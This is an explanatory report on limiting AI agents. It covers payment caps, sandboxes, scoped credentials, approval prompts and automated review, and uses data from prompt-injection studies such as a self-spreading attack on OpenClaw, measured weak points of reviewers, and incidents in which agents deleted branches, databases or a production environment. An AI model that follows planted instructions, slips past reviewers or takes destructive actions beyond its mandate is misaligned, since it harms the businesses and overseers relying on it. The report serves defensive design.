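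A sandbox would do less for the refund agent than for a coding agent, because the refund agent runs no code of its own. The network rule could limit the agent to the model provider, the order database, the payment service and the email service. But the email service will deliver to anyone, so the agent can still send customer data to a stranger. The shop has to limit the recipients in the email service itself.

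### A comparison on the OpenClaw assistant

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, tested three of these controls against the same attack on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines. OpenClaw can run shell commands, manage files and exchange messages on chat platforms. The researchers counted the attack as a success only if it persisted after a restart, ran its harmful commands and spread. With no added defence, it succeeded in an average of 65% of trials across four models.

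Zhang and colleagues first added safety rules to the assistant's written instructions, at three levels taken from rules that OpenClaw users publish. General caution, such as asking before acting when in doubt, lowered the attack's success rate to 0.55. Adding a statement that outside content is data and never instructions gave 0.53, and adding a specific ban on changing the assistant's own configuration at the request of outside content gave 0.37. With 180 trials at each level, the overall fall is reliable, but the difference between 0.55 and 0.53 is well within chance. On one of the attack's three routes, the success rate rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when they added the data rule, but each figure comes from only about 60 trials, so that could also be chance.

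Even with the most specific rules, the attack succeeded more than a third of the time. The researchers found that in the failures, the model usually read the safety rule and the planted text from the same file, treated them as equally authoritative, and followed the one with more concrete steps.

Next they restricted shell commands, either by allowing only a short list of read-only ones or by switching the shell off. Harmful commands fell from 0.71 to 0. Persistence fell only from 0.79 to 0.75 and spreading from 0.76 to 0.70, because the assistant writes files through a different tool that the restriction did not cover. The researchers count an attack as successful only if it does all three things, so by their definition it now never succeeded, but they call that result misleading.

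The sandbox, a container that discards file changes when the session ends, reduced all three measures to 0. This follows from the design, so running more trials would not change the figure. Zhang and colleagues report five trials for each version of the attack in the text but 20, five for each model, in the caption to the results, so they probably ran 180 per setting here too.

The test has several limits. The attack used fixed templates and did not adapt to each defence, and the test ran in a quiet network with no people around who might have noticed it. The zero applies to an attack that needed to persist, and a sandboxed assistant could still do harm within one session using its legitimate access. The researchers did not measure how much useful work the assistant could do under each setting, so it is unclear how much the sandbox limits that work. Such limits may be one reason why none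 of the live configurations they found on GitHub had the sandbox switched on.

### The AI engineers' reply

An AI engineer can accept these results and still object to relying on limits outside the model.

One objection to sandboxes is that they break useful work. The OpenClaw sandbox defeats the attack by discarding the assistant's changes to its own files, but a user who wants the assistant to remember a lasting preference needs those changes kept. People also loosen or remove controls that slow them down. Zhang and colleagues cite an OpenClaw user who loosened the approval setting after finding that approving commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that business users who let an automated review replace most approval prompts ship about 25% more code changes, although the users who chose this may have been more productive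 anyway.

Enforced controls also cannot detect when a permitted action is a mistake. If a colleague has already refunded the broken kettle by bank transfer, a second refund through the agent is still permitted because it is under £50 and goes to a real customer with a real order. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists similar harms that need no attacker, such as an agent misreading a vague request and overwriting the wrong files or sending information to the wrong person. The paper is a conceptual framework, so it does not show how common these harms are. NVIDIA's sandbox guidance explicitly excludes inaccurate output and treats it as the user's responsibility.

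Finally, an agent can misuse access it was meant to have. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its own agents did more than the user intended. One agent deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to alter the structure of a production database. Narrower permissions might have prevented all three incidents, but only if someone had known in advance which access to withhold. Anthropic responded with automated review, which missed 17% of such actions in testing.

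These objections are sound, but not all of them are reasons to rely on instructions instead. A payment service that refuses a second refund on the same order would prevent the kettle mistake if the bank transfer appeared in its records. The objections are strongest against a sandbox used as the only defence and weakest against narrow limits in the affected system.

### How far better models change the answer

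The AI engineer can also point out that more resistant models are available than those in the OpenClaw test. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports a benchmark in which attackers had 15 attempts at each target. They succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5, 20.0% against GPT 5.6 Sol and 43.9% against GPT 5.6 Luna. The rate for Opus 4.8, which is only a couple of months older than Opus 5, was 5.5%.

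Browser agents improved even faster. In May 2026, attackers hijacked Opus 4.8 in a browser 31.5% of the time before safeguards. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the zero comes from tests in Anthropic's own software and the 31.5% excludes Anthropic's safeguards. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, was more excited by the Opus 5 result than by any of the model's other scores and called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Models have also become less likely to overstep their limits when no one is attacking them. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude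 Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

If attempts were independent, a 2.0% chance of success within 15 attempts would become about 13% within 100 and 74% within 1,000. The benchmark results suggest that these estimates are too high. A single attempt against GPT 5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, which would give about 38% within 15 independent attempts, but the measured rate was 20.0%. This is probably because some targets are easy and others very hard. The 2.0% rate could still rise with more attempts.

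The shop also cannot assume that a model's score in one setting will hold in another. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but on a graphical desktop without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If an AI engineer moved the agent from Sol to Luna, perhaps to save money, the attacker's success rate on the benchmark would more than double, but a cap in the payment service would stay the same. Schneier also sees no general fix for prompt injection, but thinks defenders are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A more resistant model makes the shop's losses rarer, while the cap still limits their size.

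### The blast radius of the refund agent

Like David C, Brauchler assesses a system by assuming the model will behave as badly as it can. For the refund agent, that means adding up the refunds the payment service would allow.

| Limits in the payment service | Largest possible loss in a day |
|---|---|
| £50 per refund, one refund per ticket, 1,000 tickets | £50,000 |
| The same, plus at most 20 refunds an hour | 20 × 24 × £50 = £24,000 |
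| The same, plus a daily total of £2,000 | £2,000 |

The hourly limit still allows 480 refunds a day. Of the limits in the table, only the daily total keeps the loss small, and it does so even if somebody sets the others incorrectly. If nobody checks the agent over a three-day weekend, the shop could lose £72,000 without the daily total and £6,000 with it.

The total can also delay refunds to honest customers. If a tenth of the 1,000 daily tickets deserve a refund and the average refund is £25, the shop owes £2,500 a day, and about 20 customers would have to wait for a person. An attacker could also use up the total early in the morning and make everybody else wait. The shop should therefore base the figure on its own refund records. It could also reduce an attacker's potential gain by refunding only the card that bought the item, and never more than the price.

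None of this limits the loss of data. Rittenhouse and Johnson warn against giving one agent access to sensitive data, contact with the outside world and exposure to untrusted text, and the refund agent has all three. If it can read every order and email anyone, one planted instruction might expose every customer's orders, and a daily total can't undo that. Limiting it to reading the ticket sender's orders and emailing only that sender means the worst leak is sending a customer their own order history.

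### Failures that only good behaviour prevents

Even with all these limits, the refund agent could send a grieving customer a sarcastic email. An output filter might catch swearing but would probably miss contempt. The shop could prevent rude emails entirely by using fixed templates, but then it would not need a model to write them.

A wrong refusal is harder still, because enforced controls can stop the agent from paying but cannot make it pay when it should. If each day 100 customers deserve a refund and the agent wrongly refuses three of them, more than 1,000 people a year lose money the shop owes them. The payment service would have no record of a problem, because no payment took place. The agent can also invent a returns policy, or grant a £30 refund that the shop's policy forbids.

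For these failures, the model is the main control the shop has, although Rittenhouse and Johnson write that "the model is never the control". The AI engineer is responsible for improving that control through better instructions, a better model and tests on past tickets.

### Which limits to enforce

OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most serious thing an agent can do before another person or system has to make an independent decision. A workable rule based on this idea is to assume, for each tool, that the model does whatever would hurt the business most, and to multiply the harm from the worst single use by the number of times the agent could repeat it before somebody noticed. If the business owner could not accept the result, the limit has to be an enforced control. Otherwise, an instruction is enough. If software cannot tell harmful uses from harmless ones and the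 possible harm is too large to accept, the agent should either need a person's approval or not have the tool.

Under this rule, the daily refund total, the order look-up and the email recipients need enforced limits, but the tone of the emails does not.

The case of the invoice agent that tries to renew a document-signing subscription is harder to decide. Suppose the agent's payment limit is £500, the renewal costs £300, the vendor is approved and the company could easily bear the loss. An instruction not to renew subscriptions is enough if the company can cancel the plan at the end of any month. If the renewal commits the company for three years, the company also needs a limit outside the model, because the £500 limit applies only to the first payment and the agent could do the same with every approved vendor whose subscription is about to lapse.

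The payment service cannot distinguish the two kinds of renewal by amount, but it could pay only invoices that match a purchase order, the company's own record of something it has agreed to buy. A renewal that nobody ordered would then go to a person, so the payment service should enforce this limit. But every genuine invoice without a purchase order would also wait. A company that raises orders for only half its spending might reasonably apply the check to contracts and rely on the instruction for small monthly plans.

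## Deciding whose identity and credentials the agent uses

The payment service can enforce a £50 cap without identifying who requested the refund. But it has to identify the refund agent to give it a lower limit than a supervisor, or to cut it off without cutting off anyone else. It can do that only from the credential sent with the request, and the shop can choose from four kinds.

### Four identities for the same refund

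The quickest option is for the agent to use a person's own account. Suppose Priya works in customer service and can already read orders and issue refunds. The AI engineer connects the agent to her login and has it working the same afternoon, without asking another team. Coding agents often work this way because they run on an engineer's laptop, where the engineer is already logged in. The one real merit of this arrangement is that the agent cannot reach anything Priya cannot. But her access includes permissions that a sensible employee might need only rarely, and the agent has them all the time. The agent also stops working when Priya leaves and IT closes her account.

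A shared service account is a single account that several programs use. The shop may already have one that the website and a nightly returns job use to reach the payment service. It is convenient for the AI engineer, who can copy an existing key, and for the operations staff, who have only one key to look after.

An application identity belongs to one application, in this case the refund system as a whole. Platform security engineers tend to find it convenient because they have given identities to ordinary applications for years and already have the procedures.

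A dedicated agent identity takes the most work to set up, and it most helps the people who later have to investigate a refund. OpenAI advises companies to keep this identity separate from staff accounts and to treat it as a combination of facts, including the running software, the task and the session.

| Identity | What the log shows after a £40 refund | What the shop can revoke |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's own account | Priya refunded £40, whether she or the agent did it | Priya's access, which stops her work too |
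| Shared service account | The payments account refunded £40, which could mean the agent, the website or the returns job | The shared key, which stops all three |
| Application identity | The refund application refunded £40 | The application and every agent inside it |
| Dedicated agent identity | The refund agent refunded £40, and for which ticket and customer if the credential carries them | The agent alone, or one task |

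The last two rows differ little for an organization with one agent in one application. They differ more when an application contains several agents or when agents start other agents.

None of these identities by itself limits what the agent can do. An agent with its own identity and Priya's permissions can do as much damage as one using Priya's account, although the shop will trace the damage to the agent sooner. Agents still commonly use API keys, passwords and shared service accounts, and several departments often share responsibility for agent identities, according to Cloud Security Alliance research described in Help Net Security's *AI agents behave like users, but don't follow the same rules*.

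### One refund with a short-lived credential

A standing key works for every order until somebody cancels it. The alternative is a credential that covers one task and then expires. OpenAI describes the general scheme, and for the broken kettle it could work like this:

1. **The shop creates a task.** A logged-in customer submits ticket 4821 about a £40 kettle. Ordinary software opens a task that covers this customer's order and a refund of up to £40. It has to do this before the model reads the ticket, because otherwise a planted instruction could help to write the task.
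2. **A token service issues a task token.** The token is a signed record that names the task, the customer who started it and the running copy of the agent. Because the service ties the token to that copy, a thief who steals the token should not be able to use it from another machine.
3. **The harness exchanges the token.** When the model asks for the refund, the harness presents the task token and receives a narrower credential. This one works only at the payment service, only for a refund on this order, and only for five minutes. If the model had asked to refund somebody else's order, the token service would have refused to issue a credential.
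4. **The payment service checks the credential.** It confirms the signature, the expiry time, the order and the amount, and that nobody has already used the credential. Then it moves the money.
5. **The credentials expire.** The narrow one lapses after five minutes and the task token when the ticket closes. If something goes wrong sooner, the shop has to cancel them itself.

Even with the daily total in place, a thief with a stolen standing key could take £2,000 a day until somebody noticed, while one with the kettle credential could trigger at most one £40 refund.

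The scheme does not help if the customer is lying about the kettle, because the refund is still within the task. It also adds work in honest cases. If the customer mentions a broken toaster from another order halfway through the exchange, the task does not cover it, and OpenAI recommends pausing for a new decision instead of quietly widening the access. Every refund also depends on the token service, so a fault there would stop all of them.

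Companies can buy products that do much of this. Help Net Security's *Postman Passport controls API access without exposing credentials* (2026) describes a product that, like Anthropic's vault and proxy, keeps real credentials away from the agent. It checks the requested action, host and path before accessing the stored keys. Each agent gets a temporary identity for its task, derived from a permanent one, and any agent it starts receives only some of its permissions.

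### Why builders choose the broad option

Scoping a credential takes days, most of them spent waiting. The AI engineer has to ask the payments team whether a key can cover only refunds, ask the database team for access to single orders, and persuade the platform team to set up the token exchange. NetFoundry found that the average network change takes eight days, and a request that involves three teams is unlikely to be much faster. The engineer can probably already open a configuration file that contains a key with full access.

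The engineer also doesn't know what access to ask for, because the agent picks its steps as it goes. After a week of real tickets, the refund agent may turn out to need delivery records because many complaints concern parcels that never arrived. An engineer who expects several such surprises has good reason to ask for more access than the agent needs on the first day.

The last reason, which gets less attention, is that a permission failure can look like a model failure. Suppose the payment service denies a refund because the credential doesn't cover it. The harness passes an error code to the model, which apologises to the customer and closes the ticket, or tries the same call four more times. The AI engineer's dashboard shows an unresolved ticket, just as it would if the model had misunderstood the request. The engineer may spend a day rewriting the instructions. When somebody swaps in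 the broad key, the failures stop and the agent appears to have improved.

That last problem is easy to fix, since the harness can count denied calls separately from bad decisions. OpenAI advises letting operators see which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception. It is harder to know what access the agent needs, but the shop could run it on old tickets against a test copy of the payment service, with broad permissions and no real money. The shop could then set the agent's permissions based on the calls it makes. Rare needs would still come up after launch.

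This suggests that the AI engineer should supply the list of calls, because nobody else knows it, and that the platform security engineer should be the accountable owner of the agent's identity and of the service that issues its credentials. One such service can cover every agent in the company, so the next AI engineer has no setup to do.

### The 1Password and Postman surveys

Two 2026 surveys, one by 1Password and one by Postman, show how often companies take the broad option. Both firms sell products for this problem, so they gain if it looks serious. 1Password sells access management for people and agents, and Postman, which makes tools for building and testing APIs, sells Passport.

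1Password surveyed 1,000 full-time staff, half in IT or security and half developers or engineers, at American firms with at least 250 employees. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports that 40% of the developers gave agents persistent access, which stays in place after the task ends. In handling their own secrets, 24% wrote credentials directly into code, scripts or configuration files, and 20% sent them to colleagues by Slack, email or similar. Employers expected or encouraged 65% of the developers to use agents, but only 33% said they had a secure way to do so. 1Password separately reports that 53% of technical employees give agents overly permissive access.

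Atwell attributes this to secure methods being cumbersome while companies want engineers to ship code constantly. The survey didn't test that explanation, but its other half, IT and security staff, can be used to check the rival one, that developers are careless and security staff are not. Among IT and security staff, 26% wrote credentials into code, compared with 24% of developers, a difference that could be due to chance. They were clearly more likely to share credentials by message (27% to 20%). They also used a dedicated vault more often (64% to 57%) and reported more methods of every kind, perhaps because they handle more secrets. So they are not necessarily worse than developers, but they take the same shortcuts.

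Of the 1,000 respondents, 27% said their company had suffered a security incident or breach caused by software accounts with too many permissions, as did 33% of developers who use agents. Surplus permissions matter most when an agent follows instructions in untrusted content, and 47% of the developers had seen an agent take an unintended action after doing so.

The most common credential problem on the list, however, was disruptions, outages or delays from causes such as expired or revoked credentials, which about 38% reported. One senior network administrator described a major outage that began when an agent used an expired credential. Nobody noticed until things broke, and tracing the fault took a long time because the company kept almost no records of what its software accounts did. Short-lived credentials expire by design, so a team that adopts them without automatic renewal and usable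 logs may have more outages. An AI engineer who raises this has a legitimate concern. The 38% and 27% are shares of companies, though, and don't measure how bad each event was.

Postman surveyed a larger and more international group of 8,953 developers, architects and executives, according to *AIエージェントが増えるのに「人間向けAPIのまま」では何が問題か*, an article on the Japanese technology news site ITmedia. Of these, 39.7% had not started on credentials and identity for agents, 30.1% let agents share the credentials of ordinary API clients, 22.1% left credentials in environment variables or files, and about a third gave each agent its own identity. These shares add up to more than 100%, so companies evidently do several of these at once. Another vendor, Gravitee, found a much lower figure for separate identities, 17%, in a survey of 900 senior technology leaders in the United States and Britain, reported in *Enterprises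 Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026). The figures differ, perhaps because of who answered or how each firm worded the question, so neither is a reliable estimate for companies in general.

Postman compared "API-first" companies, which design an API before the software around it, with companies that do not work this way at all. The API-first companies were more likely to keep an inventory of their agents, name an owner for each and give each its own identity. Oddly, they were also more likely to let agents share ordinary credentials: 43.2% did, compared with 23.0% of the others, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*.

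API-first companies probably share credentials with agents more often because more of them run agents. ITmedia reports that they were 2.6 times as likely to run agents in production, but they were only 1.9 times as likely to share credentials with them. A company with no agents can't share credentials with them, so among companies that do run agents, the API-first ones may share less often than the rest. Neither article gives the sharing rate for only the companies that run agents. ITmedia also gives the same 43.2% as the share of API-first companies with agents in production, which could be a coincidence or a mislabelled figure in one of the two articles. Postman cautions that the survey shows only correlation, and that its API-first group leans towards executives, who may not know what their teams do each day.

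Even so, the result is believable, because a company can list every agent and its owner while half of the agents still log in with the same key.

### Amazon's Kiro and the engineer's permissions

In December 2025, customers in one of AWS's two mainland China regions lost access to Cost Explorer, its spending tracker. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the outage lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to the system. Kiro concluded that the best course was to delete the environment and rebuild it. The newspaper's account, summarized in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, rests on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions, and that the engineers did not need the second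 person's approval that is normally required.

In a public rebuttal, Amazon called the event brief and extremely limited, and blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, saying the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

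The two sides agree that the outage happened and that the engineer's permissions were too broad. They disagree about a second incident, which the newspaper linked to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon said the claim that the incident affected AWS was entirely false, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it took place elsewhere in Amazon. But they mainly disagree about what to call the cause of the outage.

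Gizmodo replied to Amazon that a person could have made the same error, but that in this case an agent did. Both accounts are accurate, since the role made the deletion possible and Kiro chose to do it. Amazon's version is more useful for preventing the next outage, because a role that cannot delete a live environment stops both engineers and agents from doing so by mistake. But "the same issue could occur" describes only what is possible, and the risk also depends on how often it happens. An engineer may hold a dangerous permission for years and never consider using it, knowing that customers depend on the system, while an agent with the same role may treat deletion as an ordinary way to finish a task.

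Amazon, which sells Kiro to customers, said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Neither Amazon nor the newspaper's sources provided figures, although one senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Settling the matter would require comparing the proportion of changes that cause damage when made by people and by agents with the same permissions.

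Cases outside Amazon have the same mixture of causes. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete, and it deleted a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. He blamed the setup, and he blamed himself for letting the agent make and carry out the changes without the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

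It is also unclear which user Amazon meant by "user error". Jason Meller of 1Password, quoted in Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, would hold whoever authorised the agent's access responsible, regardless of who typed the prompts. Kiro was using an engineer's role, so that could be the person who set up the role or the engineer who let Kiro use it. Setting up the role is typically a platform security decision, while letting an agent use it is typically a builder's, and possibly neither person thought of it as granting access to an agent.

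Amazon responded by requiring peer review for production access, but The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. A separate identity for Kiro, with permission to change Cost Explorer but not to delete its environment, would have prevented this outage even if the engineer's role had stayed too broad. Kiro could still have broken the service with a bad change it was allowed to make.

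## Deciding which actions need approval, and from whom

After the Kiro outage, Amazon required a second person's review for production access. Some useful actions are too risky for an agent to take without approval. An organisation has to decide which actions those are, and whether the user, a colleague or another model should approve them. Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, because their users see approval prompts frequently.

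### Five ways to check an agent

An agent in Anthropic's incident log was asked to "clean up old branches", the parallel copies of a project's code. It deleted the branches on the shared server that matched a pattern, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

The harness could have shown the user that command and waited for approval. Platform security engineers like this because a named person approves each change, which leaves a record and someone to ask about it. AI engineers dislike it because the agent stalls whenever it needs approval and its user is away. Security engineers should worry most that users will start approving prompts without reading them.

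Rather than asking for approval before each action, an agent can write a plan for the user to approve before it starts. AI engineers then face one interruption instead of fifty, and it comes when a misunderstanding is easiest to correct. But a plan describes work that hasn't happened yet, which worries security engineers. "Remove stale branches" sounds sensible but doesn't specify which branches, and if the agent meets a planted instruction halfway through, the plan won't have covered it.

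Under automated review, a second model checks the command and allows or blocks it. This appeals to both groups because the agent keeps working and the review doesn't suffer from human fatigue. AI engineers fear that the reviewer will block legitimate work, and security engineers fear that an attacker who fooled one model can fool another. The reviewer runs outside the agent, but its verdict is a model's judgement, so it is not an enforced control.

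A sandbox removes most of the need to ask for approval. Security engineers tend to like this option best, and AI engineers like getting fewer approval requests once someone has configured it. But a sandbox would not have settled whether the agent should be allowed to delete the branches, because they were on a shared server. A sandboxed agent can reach that server only if someone opens the sandbox to it, and then someone still has to decide whether the agent may delete things there.

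Finally, the user could have switched the checks off, an option whose name in Claude Code includes the word "dangerously". Both groups can accept this in a throwaway container with no credentials, but on a laptop logged in to live systems, it is the setting security engineers fear most.

### What people do with approval prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in its March report. This high approval rate alone cannot establish that users are inattentive. If only one command in 100 deserves refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands.

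Anthropic contrasts this with plans, which users reject 39% of the time, so people evidently read them. But a user who rejects a plan in Claude Code chooses to keep planning and tells the agent what to change, so many rejections are probably about design rather than danger. The 39% therefore doesn't measure how often people would notice a dangerous step.

Some evidence also suggests that people defer to an agent that argues for its proposal. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 analysts used Claude Code to judge a fictional advice programme for farms. Each analyst made four choices of method, each between two reasonable options, and the researchers had secretly instructed the agent to favour one option at random. The analysts chose the agent's favourite 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if it had no influence. Analysts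 who already had a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the experiment covered a single task, as UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases* points out. People may resist more when a step could destroy something. Still, like the analysts, anyone who approves an agent's plan is judging a proposal that the agent has framed.

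To find out whether people notice danger in individual permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way.

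The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Automated review blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that automated review had allowed, so requiring both to approve would have blocked 943 commands.

| Who checks | Stopped, of 1,000 dangerous commands | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 136 | 864 |
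| A person who has already answered 50 or more prompts | about 50 | about 950 |
| Automated review | 890 | 110 |
| Automated review and a person | 896 | 104 |

Adding a human reviewer to the automated one would stop only about six more commands in 1,000. That estimate is for people answering routine prompts, and a colleague who sees two unusual requests a week might do far better.

Approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention after many prompts, only partly explains why testers in the study missed dangerous commands, though people commonly blame it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 prompts, so they missed most of them even at the start.

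Approval prompts also often contain very little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user saw a prompt, but it was uninformative. For example, a request to run a Python script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, which the user can't judge from the file name.

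### How much weight the tester study can bear

Anthropic built the reviewer that performed best in the comparison, and the company has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption. The testers were also not working on their own code. Developers whose own projects are at stake might read more carefully than people paid to finish a session, and testers in a safe environment may reasonably assume that nothing can go wrong. On the other hand, people usually try harder when they know they are being evaluated. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of how often working developers catch dangerous commands. But even if developers caught four times as many as the testers, they would still do worse than the reviewer, which caught 89%.

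*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, supports the general picture, though it did not measure a catch rate. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. This matters because a command can delete data or expose a secret without leaving any trace in the code they review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more prompts.

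Wu and colleagues recruited developers through LinkedIn and a paid survey platform, and the developers reported their own habits. People seldom exaggerate their carelessness, so the true share may be higher.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, which gives a more favorable account of practitioners. They did weigh an action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, and the environment the agent was running in. They set firmer boundaries around sensitive data, privileged access and destructive actions than around small changes. They also relaxed their scrutiny when they were short of time or trusted the agent. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the user may just have been tired.

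### How automated review decides, and what gets past it

Claude Code's automated review, which Anthropic calls auto mode, checks only some actions. File reads, searches and edits inside the project folder mostly go ahead without review, since a developer can undo an edit through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and calls to outside services, go to the reviewer.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations, which could persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and the tool results, where an attacker's text would arrive. If a web page tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a stranger's address and the agent tries to, the reviewer can detect that the user did not ask for this, even though it never receives the page.

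In the version that Anthropic described in March, the reviewer first made a quick decision to allow or block each action, with instructions to block when in doubt. It then reasoned at length only about the actions it had initially decided to block. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the longer reasoning cut this to 0.4%. But the longer reasoning also let more harmful actions through. On 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped what its user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to the 17% mentioned earlier. That 17% is only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

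In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code) has not asked the agent to overwrite the shared history, but the request could be mistaken for permission. The invoice agent has the same problem. When an agent infers too much from a vague request, the error is hard for a reviewer to catch because the reviewer may make the same inference.

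When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and typically looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Wrong blocks therefore usually do little harm, though there may be many of them. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer that catches 89% of dangerous calls and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the others would stop 89 dangerous calls and about 400 harmless ones out of every 100,000. An AI engineer who complains that most blocks are mistakes and a security engineer who answers that the reviewer stops most of the danger would both be right.

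Anthropic also commissioned tests from outside firms. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, Apollo tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen, and the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% is the miss rate against attacks designed to find the reviewer's weak points, so it is more relevant to a security engineer, who has to plan for attackers, than the miss rate in ordinary use.

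Another firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with automated review on. This is weak evidence that the reviewer helped, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without any review. The effect of review is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% when OpenAI's own automated review was on. OpenAI has since released a newer version of that reviewer.

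Evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, scoring how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of sessions with automated review. Users chose their own approval mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

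Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In March it conceded that moving to automated review is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The August figures compare the automated reviewer with people as they typically behave, so they do not contradict this.

### Users had already loosened the settings

Whether automated review is an improvement depends on what it replaces, and many users were not approving actions manually. By June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code from the command line had written their own rule to let shell commands run without approval. Five percent of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything the user can. So nearly everyone who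 wrote such a rule had effectively allowed full shell access. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

Few of these users probably thought they were making a security decision. The twentieth request to run Python in an afternoon is annoying, and a rule that allows Python stops the requests. Platform security engineers may be relying on manual approval when half of their colleagues have already switched it off.

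A sandbox also reduces the annoyance, because the agent asks for approval only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox's limits. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic added one to Claude Code after finding that users approved roughly 93% of prompts, and it cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. Other companies may see a smaller drop if their work needs more outside access. If the tester study is any guide, fewer prompts would not make people good reviewers, since even fresh testers missed most dangerous commands. The main security benefit is that the sandbox limits what a command approved by mistake can reach.

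Some security engineers would prefer users to write careful rules in advance instead of answering prompts. In an experiment by Yan, described by Salerno and colleagues, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions using individual approvals, automated review, or policies they wrote themselves about which consequences to allow. The self-written policies blocked less overreach than either alternative. Most people may be no better at predicting what an agent will do than at reading its prompts, which would be a reason to leave the rules to someone whose job is to write them.

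### Who gets automated review by default

Anthropic introduced automated review on Team plans in March 2026, and an administrator had to approve it before anyone could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). On 14 August, it became the default for new sessions on Team plans and on the individual Pro and Max plans, so Team administrators who did not want it had to opt out.

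Enterprise customers, and those who use Claude through its API or a cloud provider, stayed on manual approval. Anthropic said this would give administrators time to review the change, and that it planned to switch these customers within about a month. The split makes some sense, because an individual subscriber mostly risks their own files, whereas one setting in a large company may cover thousands of laptops that the platform team is responsible for. But a developer on an individual plan may also put an employer's systems at risk if they are logged in to them.

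The delay has since ended for Claude Code. From version 2.1.283, which was out by early November, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in automated review on every plan and provider. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start in manual mode. Unattended runs also start in manual mode, and in these Claude Code refuses any call that would need approval unless somebody has arranged for approval in advance.

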